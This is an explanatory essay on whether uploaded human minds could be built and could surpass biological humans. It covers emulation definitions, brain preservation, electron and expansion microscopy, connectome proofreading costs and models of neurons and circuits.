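# Uploaded minds: whether they will surpass biological humans, and how soon

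## What is an uploaded mind, and what would count as surpassing humans?

An uploaded mind, or upload, would be a particular person's mind running on a computer. The usual proposal is to record the structure of that person's brain in very fine detail, then build software in which each part behaves as the matching part of the brain did. If the copy were good enough, the software would respond as the person would have, with the same memories, skills and temperament. No human upload exists, and nobody has yet fully emulated an animal's brain.

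Two broader terms come up often. A digital mind is any computer system capable of subjective experience, which could include an AI with no human original. A digital person is a computer-based being with a human-like mind and a claim to be treated as a person. A conscious upload would be both.

### What there is to copy

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons through branching fibres called dendrites. When enough signals arrive close together, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along another fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. The brain learns through this process, called plasticity, which is why people who want to copy a mind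 care so much about synapses. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread more widely and alter how whole groups of neurons behave.

The usual figure for a human brain is 86 billion neurons. A review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, gives that number, along with 84 billion other cells, and places only 16 billion of the neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. But Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the total and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the Oxford technical report that shaped the modern debate, estimate at least 100 trillion separate synapse strengths. Because an upload has to come from one person's brain, uncertainty about the average matters less than the differences between people. Studies of the cortex have found neuron counts varying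 by 100 per cent or more from one person to another.

### Emulation and simulation

In computer science, an "emulator" is a program that lets a computer run software written for an older machine by reproducing how that machine works. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. They distinguish a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which mimics the internal causes of those results at some suitable level of detail.

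They also give a stricter version in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t. One rule, f, takes the present state and the inputs I and gives the next state: x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second rule, g, turns the state into output: O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. The model simulates the system if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A simulation can therefore produce the right outputs using entirely different rules from the original's.

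No model of a brain could meet the strict definition if it were taken literally. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the model and the original grows until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An upload would do something the original might have done, though not exactly what the original would have done.

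Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep this distinction and illustrate it with a diary. A language model, an AI system that learns to continue text, may reproduce a person's style and opinions very well if it is trained on their diary. But if it is asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the actual memory trace, or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A better language model would invent the missing memories more convincingly, but it could not recover them, because they are not in its training data.

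A chatbot built from someone's messages, emails and voice recordings is in the same position, and so is one built from a much fuller record. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that recording everything a person experiences and does in a lifetime would take less than 2 × 10^14 bits. Spread over at least 10^14 synapses, that is at most two bits per synapse, which leaves out where each synapse leads. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of those connections would be about eighteen times longer than the lifetime recording. Brains are not wired at random, so a more efficient code would shorten the list, but the recording would still be a record of experiences and actions, not of synapses.

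A model can have as many neurons as a human brain, and even start from a scan of a real person, without being an upload. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that ran a model of 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The team worked out the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show single cells, so the team filled in the rest with educated guesses, and the result did not contain the author's memories. The model also had only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain.

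There is no official list of requirements for an uploaded mind. Schons proposes four: a wiring diagram; certain non-neuronal cells and modulating systems such as hormones; accurate neural activity; and plasticity. Schons finds no existing model with all four. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on a scale from pure simulation to full emulation, and reserve "whole brain" for those that include at least 90 per cent of the neurons. They add that a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one, because they measure separately how closely its predictions match the living brain.

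Sandberg and Bostrom divide success into levels, which helps because people often mean different things by "brain emulation". The lowest levels are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them, none of which can be run. Next comes a model with the general activity of a brain, such as sleep and waking, and then one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of a human being, but not of any particular person. The fifth level, the minimum for an upload, is an individual brain emulation. Its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and it keeps most of the original's memories and skills. The top level has three parallel tests: whether the emulation can fill a social role, such as a job; whether it has subjective experience; and whether it is the same person as the original, or at least that person's surviving continuation.

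Sandberg and Bostrom say they do not know how these last three relate to one another or to the rungs below. The order is loose, since a good chatbot might do a dead colleague's work, and perhaps fool some of the colleague's friends, without coming close to the fifth rung.

### From speculation to roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of uploading a mind to the British scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people gradually replacing their brain cells with artificial ones. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's central computer stores the citizens' minds between lives. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful technical study in 1989. He thought a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections was a few decades off.

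The most famous description of uploading comes from *Mind Children* (1988), a book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes a robot surgeon operating on a patient who stays awake. The robot measures the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that models that layer. While the patient holds down a button, the program's signals override those of the tissue. If the patient feels no difference, the robot connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. In the end the skull is empty, the mind is in the computer and the abandoned body dies. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that uploading would start this way, because the equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain and take over its functions at the same time. The plans that researchers take seriously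 today begin with a dead brain that has been preserved and sliced.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would follow if brain copying arrived before human-level AI. He compared uploading to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding how it works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, one might copy a brain by knowing how its small units behave, even with very little understanding of how they produce thought. Most later work makes the same assumption and takes up Hanson's question of how people who can be copied would affect wages.

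The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought uploading to a much wider readership. In Psychology Today's *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think* (2000), he predicted that within thirty years billions of robots the size of blood cells would scan the brain as they moved through its capillaries. He remains confident that humans will merge with their machines by mid-century, according to The New Republic's *The Prophet*. In 2010 a writer for Scientific American visited researchers whose work was supposed to lead toward Kurzweil's vision and found that none of them took it seriously.

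The 2008 roadmap, which came out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, changed the discussion mainly by listing the assumptions behind brain emulation. It also called for experiments that could prove them wrong. The 2025 report drew on much better data, and in it Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

### Five conditions

For uploaded people to exist in numbers and outdo biological humans, five things must all hold.

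1. Someone can scan a human brain finely enough to record whatever makes that person who they are.
2. Engineers can turn the scan into a model that runs and behaves as the person did.
3. The running model is a conscious person, and does not merely act like one.
4. It runs cheaply enough, and fast enough, for more than a handful to exist.
5. Society allows it.

The first two are linked, because how fine the scan must be depends on how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's case depends on what they call scale separation. A programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring its electrons, since the small-scale physics doesn't affect the logic. Turbulent water has no level below which the details can be ignored. If brains are like computers in this respect, a model can use averages in place of the details below some scale, perhaps that of the synapse. Sandberg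 and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulence instead.

The two main technical documents barely address the third condition, by choice. Sandberg and Bostrom stop at the fifth rung of their ladder, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality. So even fast laboratory progress would not by itself settle whether an upload would be conscious. The last two conditions are economic and political. Hanson expects that some people would volunteer even if the process destroyed their brains, and that investors would pay for it. He thinks the number of uploads would be limited mainly by their cost and by opposition to them.

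All of these conditions holding together is less likely than any one of them holding. Someone who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold should give all of them together about 33 per cent. But some of the consequences do not require every condition. An emulation that acts like a skilled lawyer could take a lawyer's job whether or not it feels anything, and Hanson points out that many people would believe it did feel. If only the third condition failed, the world could fill with very capable machines modelled on people without any uploaded person having surpassed anyone.

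### Five senses of "surpass"

The simplest comparison is speed. A model that runs in real time has one second of experience for each second on the clock, and one that runs faster has more. Moravec imagines an upload turning a dial to think a thousand times faster, which gives it time to work out whether to catch a falling object. A model can also run slower than a biological brain, as the Fudan model did at 1/120 of real time.

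Uploads could also surpass humans in number, even if no individual upload were exceptional. A biological adult takes about twenty years to raise and train, but Hanson notes that a copy of a trained upload is ready for work as soon as there is a computer to run it.

Surpassing humans in ability is harder than surpassing them in speed, and writers on uploading often confuse the two. A faithful emulation has the same talents as its original. Running it faster gives it more time to think, which helps with many problems, but it will still make the same kinds of mistakes. An upload will be more able than any human only if someone improves it. Moravec assumes that uploads will improve themselves, first by delaying the onset of boredom and then by enlarging their memories. But Hanson's porting argument was attractive because nobody would need to understand how the brain works at a high level, and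 without that understanding nobody would know what to edit. Improving a mind may therefore come much later than copying one. Trial and error could shorten the delay, since one can test a change on a copy and go back to the saved version, though the copy may object to being experimented on.

An upload could also live longer. Moravec and Hanson both expect uploads to have stored backups, so an accident would erase only the experiences since the last save. Hanson also warns that an upload might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. If so, a faster upload would reach that limit sooner in calendar time. At a thousand times real time, an upload would go through 300 years of experience in under four months.

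Uploads could most easily fall below biological humans in quality of life. Hanson thinks that an upload with no connection to the outside world would probably go crazy or attempt suicide, and that early copies with faults in something like the hormonal control of emotion would fare no better. Thieves could copy an upload and enslave the copies, and a torturer would leave no physical evidence. Uploads could also have bodies of their choice and freedom from disease, but nothing in the technology makes these outcomes more likely than the bad ones. Whether an upload's life has any quality at all depends on the third condition.

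The five can also conflict. Cheap copying gives uploads their advantage in number, but it leads Hanson to expect falling wages and lives that may be hard or short.

Surpassing humans means outperforming them, which is different from replacing them in their jobs, in politics, or in the extreme case on Earth altogether. A few hundred brilliant uploads in a guarded data centre would surpass humans without replacing anyone. Uploads of ordinary talent, if numerous and cheap enough, could push biological people out of most paid work with price as their only advantage.

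## What would it take to scan a human brain?

Every method that can show the individual synapses throughout a piece of brain works on dead tissue, and the mature methods destroy that tissue. The goal is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. To follow those axons and find their synapses, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

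To scan a brain, researchers preserve it, slice or swell it, stain it, image it under a microscope, trace each neuron through the images with software, and then correct the software's mistakes. They have completed all of these steps for whole fruit fly brains. The largest human sample so far is about one cubic millimetre of cortex from an epilepsy operation. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times larger.

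### Preservation

Brain tissue starts to break down soon after its blood supply stops. In animal experiments, researchers prevent this by pumping a fixative through the blood vessels as the animal dies. The usual fixatives are aldehydes such as formaldehyde, which link neighbouring proteins until the tissue sets like a gel. If the laboratory plans to image the brain soon, it doesn't need to preserve the tissue any further.

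Someone who hopes to be scanned in fifty years also needs long-term storage. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians fix the brain by pumping in aldehyde, then add a high concentration of antifreeze and cool the brain until it vitrifies, or turns to glass without forming ice crystals. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) shows electron microscope images of a rabbit brain preserved this way. Its fine structure survived both vitrification and rewarming.

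The method has also passed an outside check on a pig brain. A representative of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which ran a prize for techniques that could keep a brain's fine structure for a century, took samples to examine. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* reports that evaluators imaged a nearly random spot in each of four slices in three dimensions. The synapses generally looked well preserved, and images from several other regions gave similar results. This is good evidence of the method's quality, though the images cover a minute fraction of the brain.

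Preserving a brain's structure could save only memories that survive a pause in brain activity, as long-term memories apparently do. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and McKenzie and colleagues note that this has no major effect on the patients' long-term memories or personalities. Short-term memory probably depends on ongoing activity, so an upload might not remember the period just before death.

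Hundreds of brains are already in cryonic storage in the United States, according to Nautilus' *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep?*. Traditional cryonics uses antifreeze without aldehydes, in the hope that doctors will one day revive the tissue. A small-scale experiment offers some support for this: German researchers vitrified slices of mouse brain, and the neurons became active again after thawing. But the lead author, Alexander German, stresses that the team did not revive a whole brain.

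People rarely die in conditions as controlled as those in a laboratory. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes a cryonics patient whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before legal death, then spent three hours in the cold before the antifreeze reached it. After four years in liquid nitrogen, samples of his cortex were severely shrunken but had no obvious ice damage. Researchers could identify synapses and some membranes that looked intact. The damage could have been worse, but recognising synapses in a small sample is much easier than following an axon across a brain.

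Chemical fixation looks like the better choice for uploading. Nobody knows how to undo the links that aldehydes make, which is a serious problem for revival but hardly matters for a scan. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* already lists the procedure at $45,000, most of which pays for getting a team to the patient quickly. Speed matters because the damage grows with delay. *Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue* (2026) reports more empty, unstained spaces in brain-bank tissue the longer the interval after death. Developers have since used pigs to test a version of the procedure that is compatible with physician-assisted death, where a team could be waiting.

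McKenzie and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that promote brain preservation, think there is a "non-negligible" chance of future restoration. They argue that later scientists could work out the original state of some damaged structures from what remains, but acknowledge that nobody has published a procedure that reliably keeps a whole human connectome traceable. Restoring anyone preserved today would therefore depend on two unknowns, the condition of their brain and the ability of future scientists to repair the gaps.

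### Slicing or swelling

For electron microscopy, technicians usually stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal to make the cell membranes stand out. They then cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, or repeatedly shave the surface of a block and image what is underneath. A large brain has to be divided into thicker pieces first. A human brain would make about 1.2 million one-millimetre cubes, and each cube would yield over 30,000 sections at 30 nanometres.

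Losing a few sections can ruin the trace of a neuron, since one millimetre of axon runs through 50,000 images at 20-nanometre spacing. Joins between thicker blocks of tissue also cause problems. International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that Google's software used a generative model, a type of AI that produces plausible images, to fill the small gaps between blocks of a male fly brain so that the tissue looked continuous. A human brain would have millions of such joins, and any axon matched to the wrong partner would create a false connection in the upload.

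Expansion microscopy makes brain tissue bigger before imaging it. Technicians soak a thin slice in chemicals that form a gel, then anchor the tissue's proteins to the gel. They soften the tissue and add water, which makes the gel swell evenly and carry the proteins apart while keeping their arrangement. Repeating the process with a second swelling gel can enlarge the tissue about 24 times in each direction. An ordinary light microscope, which normally blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, can then resolve details that were about 15 nanometres across before expansion.

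Expanding tissue twentyfold in each dimension multiplies its volume by 8,000, so a 1.2-litre human brain would become nearly 10 cubic metres of fragile, watery gel. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has tried expansion at close to that scale, and that distortion and inconsistency between batches remain unsolved.

### Electron and expansion microscopy compared

Until recently, only electron microscopy could trace all the neurons in a block of mammalian brain down to their synapses. *Light-microscopy-based dense connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes LICONN, a method that does this with light microscopy. It combines repeated expansion of the tissue with a general protein stain. In samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus, its accuracy was comparable to that of the best electron microscopy. The table uses figures that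 Zanichelli and colleagues collected.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Below 2 nm across; depth depends on slice thickness, 5–100 nm | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth |
| Imaging speed | 100–200 million voxels a second for a 91-beam machine, allowing for downtime | About 17 million voxels a second |
| Molecules | Very few; mainly shapes and membranes | Chosen proteins, including markers of excitatory and inhibitory synapses |
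| Equipment | $0.5–10 million per advanced instrument | A standard light microscope |

Electron microscopy usually has far more resolution than the task requires, but it is poor at distinguishing molecules. Two receptor proteins that affect a synapse differently can look the same in an electron micrograph. With expansion microscopy, researchers can attach fluorescent antibodies to the proteins they choose and image them in the same tissue as the wiring. Related methods have shown about 20 proteins in one sample. Tavakoli and colleagues also labelled a protein that reveals gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells that are hard to find with electron microscopy. But each extra round of staining takes time, and nobody yet knows which molecules a working model would need to include.

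Which method is faster depends heavily on the equipment. A 91-beam electron microscope is roughly ten times as fast as LICONN, but only a handful of facilities have several such machines. LICONN's developers used an ordinary microscope not optimised for the job, so LICONN has more room to improve. For brain-bank tissue, *Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue* favours electron microscopy for synaptic detail and expansion microscopy for imaging larger volumes.

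X-rays could be faster than either. An international collaboration called SYNAPSE has imaged tissue at one cubic millimetre per minute with synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-ray beams. At that rate, a single beam would cover a human brain in a little over two years. But the target resolution is 300 nanometres, which is fine enough to map cells and long-distance fibres but far too coarse to identify their synapses. Swelling the tissue first might make the synapses identifiable, but it would also create a much larger volume to image.

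### Tracing and proofreading

To turn the images into a map, software lines up neighbouring images and then decides which voxels belong to the same neuron. It sometimes mistakenly splits one neuron into pieces or merges two separate neurons. Merges are especially troubling for an upload, because a single one can attach thousands of synapses to the wrong cell.

People have to find and fix these errors, and in mammals the work is slow. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the cubic millimetre of human cortex. That sample contains about 16,000 cells, and the original release included only 104 corrected ones. In a similar block of mouse cortex, proofreaders have finished about 2 per cent of the neurons. They need about 40 hours to correct just the nearby branches of one large cell's axon.

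Even maps that researchers describe as complete contain unchecked parts. *Autoproof* (2025), which presents a method for automating corrections, describes checking an entire segmentation as intractable at this scale. Teams instead choose a target level of completeness and correct the fragments with the most connections. This is sensible for studying circuits, but it is unknown whether a map corrected this way would preserve a person's memories.

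Two recent advances address this bottleneck. The first is protein barcoding. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) announced a barcoding system called PRISM from the nonprofit research organisation E11 Bio. Viruses carry genes for marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own random combination, which researchers read with coloured antibodies. If two fragments on either side of a damaged slice have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, so the software no longer has to trace every nanometre between them.

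The number of possible codes doubles with each added marker, so 25 markers, each either present or absent, give 2^25 codes, or about 33.5 million. A brain of 80 billion neurons would have around 2,400 neurons for every code, but duplicates cause serious confusion mainly when the neurons are connected. If each neuron has 4,000 partners, the chance that at least one of them shares its code is about 4,000 divided by 33.5 million, or 0.012 per cent. That comes to roughly 10 million neurons in the whole brain, which matches the estimate from Zanichelli and colleagues. Their positions would help tell many of these neurons apart.

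Getting the barcodes into neurons is harder. Viruses that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. Living neurons have to make the proteins, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death, and the method cannot help people already in storage. Natural differences between neurons might replace the barcodes. McKenzie and colleagues mention that the proteins on a cell's surface can identify it, but nobody has used them to trace a whole brain.

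Researchers may also be able to read barcodes without a microscope. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes a method called Connectome-seq, in which neurons carry RNA barcodes to their synapses. Researchers isolate the synapses and sequence the pairs of barcodes in them. They have mapped more than 1,000 mouse neurons this way. Sequencing is fast and cheap, but a list of paired barcodes leaves out the size and shape of each synapse, which a model may need.

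The second advance is PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in 2025. Earlier software mostly decided whether neighbouring fragments should be joined. PATHFINDER generates many possible assemblies of the fragments, then uses a separate model with a wider view to check whether each is plausibly shaped for a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an 84-fold gain in proofreading speed on high-quality electron microscope images, but say other researchers still need to confirm it on different data.

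### From worm to mouse

Researchers made the first connectome by tracing the branches of about 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more tangled than those of a fish larva, so the same methods would cost more per neuron.

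In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a report on mapping the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. As Schons summarises it, imaging would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues give a looser figure of "upwards of $1 billion" for proofreading a mouse brain, which is still more than three times the imaging cost.

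Schons now thinks a full mouse map could take about five years and $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. That is about $1.40 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, including imaging, or one-seventieth of the zebrafish cost per neuron, even though the mouse brain is more difficult to map. The estimate is a projection from methods that have worked separately on small samples. PATHFINDER's published gain came from electron microscope images, so it would have to carry over to images of expanded tissue. This is plausible, since LICONN already uses tracing software developed for electron microscopy, but a mouse project would be the first real test.

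The money available is more modest. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. The project aims to make fast electron microscopy available to more biologists. This should help the field, but the project is not trying to scan a mammalian brain.

### How many microscopes for a human?

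LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue in 6.5 hours. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so one microscope running without a break would cover

0.001 × 8,760 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 1.3 cubic millimetres a year.

A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At about 1.3 cubic millimetres per microscope per year, scanning it would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Optics 56 times faster would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years, or 16,000 microscopes running for one year or 1,600 running for ten.

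The starting figures are sound. Zanichelli and colleagues report both the volume and the time, and their other numbers for LICONN are consistent with these. Its voxels measure 9.7 by 9.7 by 25.9 nanometres, so 0.001 cubic millimetres contains about 410 billion of them. At 17 million voxels a second, the microscope would need about 6.7 hours. The brain volume is also reasonable, since adult brains range from about 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres.

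The rest of the estimate assumes that microscopes run all year without maintenance, which none does, and that one round of imaging is enough, with no repeats and no overlap between neighbouring pieces. The factor of 56 comes from ExA-SPIM, an existing light microscope that illuminates tissue with a thin sheet of laser light. It records voxels that quickly, but its resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues think the way forward is to combine LICONN-style preparation with faster optics, but they do not yet have such a system. The 16,000 figure is therefore an engineering target, since today's method would require the impractical 900,000.

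Electron microscopy falls between the two. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about twenty 91-beam machines could image a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain in four years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging one would take about 190,000 microscope-years. They also cite an estimate that it would take 30,000 electron microscopes a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years. These estimates are reasonably close, given that the machines' effective speed varies by a factor of two. Buying 30,000 microscopes at $0.5–10 million each would cost $15–300 billion.

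Storing the images would be expensive but not impossible. At 10-nanometre resolution and two bytes per voxel, they would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Researchers have achieved 128-fold compression without harming the later tracing, and this would reduce the total to around 20 exabytes. Large commercial data centres can already hold several exabytes each.

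Proofreading is the harder obstacle. Schons gives PATHFINDER's rate as about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of human checking, as the comparison with earlier methods suggests, a mouse brain would take about 7 million hours. A human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or 9 million people working full-time for a year. Even after an 84-fold improvement, the checking would have to become almost entirely automatic. This is one reason the timetable for uploading depends so much on progress in AI.

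The scan also has to work the first time. If engineers discover afterwards that they should have stained for another protein, they cannot redo the work on a brain they have already cut up. A careful project would first scan several whole mouse brains and check that the results contain everything a model needs. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, expect that mouse connectomes could soon become feasible and call human ones a more distant goal.

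### Why not scan a living brain?

A scan that left the person alive would be far more attractive, but no known method is close to achieving one. Electron microscopy needs fixed tissue in a vacuum, and expansion microscopy pulls the tissue apart. Light can image living neurons, but brain tissue scatters it. The best light microscopes for this purpose resolve details of 500 to 1,000 nanometres and reach about 1.3 millimetres below the surface of a brain that is about 93 millimetres high. X-rays penetrate far enough, but the dose needed for synaptic detail damages even dead samples.

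MRI is safe and covers the whole brain, but its resolution is low. The voxels used for the Fudan model were three millimetres on each side, and at the brain's average density, each would contain nearly 2 million neurons. That resolution would have to improve more than a hundred-thousandfold in each direction to match an electron microscope's. Implanted electrodes can record single neurons in living people, but only hundreds or thousands at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues think the trade-off between detail and coverage is probably fundamental, and that recording every neuron in a living human brain will remain out of reach.

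In 2026 *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering* published a review of "digital twin" brains, which are models of a particular living person's brain that change as new measurements come in. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* explains the central idea of the review's lead author, Ruohan Zhang, and colleagues, which is to rank a model by how detailed, complete and easy to update its measurements are, rather than by how many neurons it contains. For a human twin, they propose combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and an MRI scan of the person's whole brain.

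Such a twin might be useful in medicine, for instance to test a treatment before giving it to the patient. But like the Fudan model, it would be mostly guesswork at the level of synapses. The reviewers want the twin to stay connected to the living brain and correct itself to match. An upload could not be corrected this way, because the brain it came from would be gone.

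## Is a map of the wiring enough to make a brain run?

To run a brain, engineers need to know not only its connectome but also how each neuron responds to its inputs, how strongly each synapse acts, and how both change with experience. For an upload, they would have to get all of this from the scan and general knowledge of brains. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge.

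### Models of a single neuron

The simplest common model of a spiking neuron is called leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming current raises the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the charge steadily leaks away again. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Between spikes, one equation describes the cell:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here V is the voltage, V_rest is its resting value, I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how fast the charge leaks. Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50, τ is 20 milliseconds, R is 100 megaohms and the input is a steady 0.25 nanoamps, so R·I is 25 millivolts. If the voltage is now −60, it rises by (−10 + 25) ÷ 20 = 0.75 millivolts in the next millisecond, to −59.25. A computer repeats this step, and on the 22nd step the voltage passes −50 and the neuron fires.

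With a resistance of 60 megaohms and the same input, R·I is only 15 millivolts, so the voltage levels off at −55 millivolts and the neuron never fires. Resistance depends partly on how many channels are open in the membrane, and an ordinary connectome does not show these channels.

Ion channels are protein pores that let charged atoms in and out of the cell. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which dates from 1952 and grew out of experiments on a giant nerve fibre in squid, includes them explicitly:

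C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a general leak. Each g is the conductance when all channels of that type are open, and each E is the voltage at which that current reverses direction. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and track how far the channels' gates have opened. Each has its own equation, because gates open and close at speeds that depend on the voltage. In this model, spikes arise from the behaviour of the channels, so the modeller doesn't have to set a threshold.

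A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into segments, each with its own channels, and lets current flow between them. It can reproduce events inside a single dendrite that the simpler models leave out. Some multi-compartment models have thousands of segments, though Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations.

| Model | What it adds | What researchers must measure |
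|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Basic spiking | Resting voltage, threshold, resistance and leak rate |
| Izhikevich (two variables, four adjustable parameters) | Bursts and other firing patterns | The cell's firing patterns under different inputs |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Spike shape and the action of each channel type | Amount of each channel type, and how fast its gates move at each voltage |
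| Multi-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley | Signals within dendrites and axons | The same for every part of the cell, plus its three-dimensional shape |

The Fudan model used a version of the first row. The lower rows are closer to biology but much harder to fill in. *Physics-constrained inference of somatic dynamics from dendritic recordings with sparse somatic supervision* (2026) describes finding the conductances and gate speeds as a critical bottleneck. Researchers usually record from a cell with a fine electrode, then use software to search for settings that reproduce the recording. Simulating individual atoms instead of channels would avoid some of this fitting, but such simulations cover a few microseconds at most, and many channels take milliseconds or longer to open.

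### Different settings, same activity

Lobsters have a small group of neurons that produces a steady three-part rhythm, with each type of neuron firing in turn. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model of it with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths and each neuron five or six versions with different mixtures of ion channels, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. In 452,516 of the simulated circuits, or 2.2 per cent, all 15 features fell within the range found in the animals.

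Six of the seven synapses could have any of the tested strengths and still be part of a working circuit. With the synapses fixed, swapping in different versions of the neurons changed the rhythm completely and in some cases silenced two of the three cells. So even a map with exact synapse strengths would not be enough to predict what a circuit does. Engineers also can't find the unknown settings by adjusting them until the activity looks right, because hundreds of thousands of different settings would meet that test.

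Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether searching a database of models is an adequate way to learn how real circuits are built. But Prinz and her co-authors also cite measurements in living tissue showing that the conductances of the same identified neuron can differ severalfold between animals.

Settings that give the same behaviour under normal conditions can give different behaviour when conditions change. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability in the Balance of Intrinsic* describes crustacean circuits that produce the same normal rhythm but break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. In *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026) found that two sets of conductances in a model neuron gave similar responses to a pulse of current, but produced different kinds of bursting when the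 potassium level outside the cell rose. An upload that matched a person in every test on an ordinary day might therefore react quite differently from them when ill or exhausted.

Ion channels may matter even more than synapses for getting a circuit to work. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) used 100 models of the crustacean circuit, each with 27 conductances inside its neurons and 7 at its synapses. They changed one group or the other by random amounts and counted how often the rhythm survived. In all 100 models, it survived changes to the synapses more often. This is awkward for uploading because connectomes show synapses best. However, this is one small circuit that produces a rhythm, and the balance could be different in a cortex that stores memories.

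Missing settings can also reverse conclusions about the wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, modelled the part of a fly's brain that learns about smells, and compared the real wiring with a version that shuffled the identities of the odour-coding cells. The model with the real wiring remembered odours better by nine percentage points when Liu tuned each version separately, but worse by nine points when Liu allowed only settings consistent with imaging of real flies. At the mixture of active cells that the imaging implied, it failed to learn, which Liu attributes to the model, not the fly. Some findings held however Liu tuned the models. For example, the fly's internal compass needed its real wiring to maintain a steady signal.

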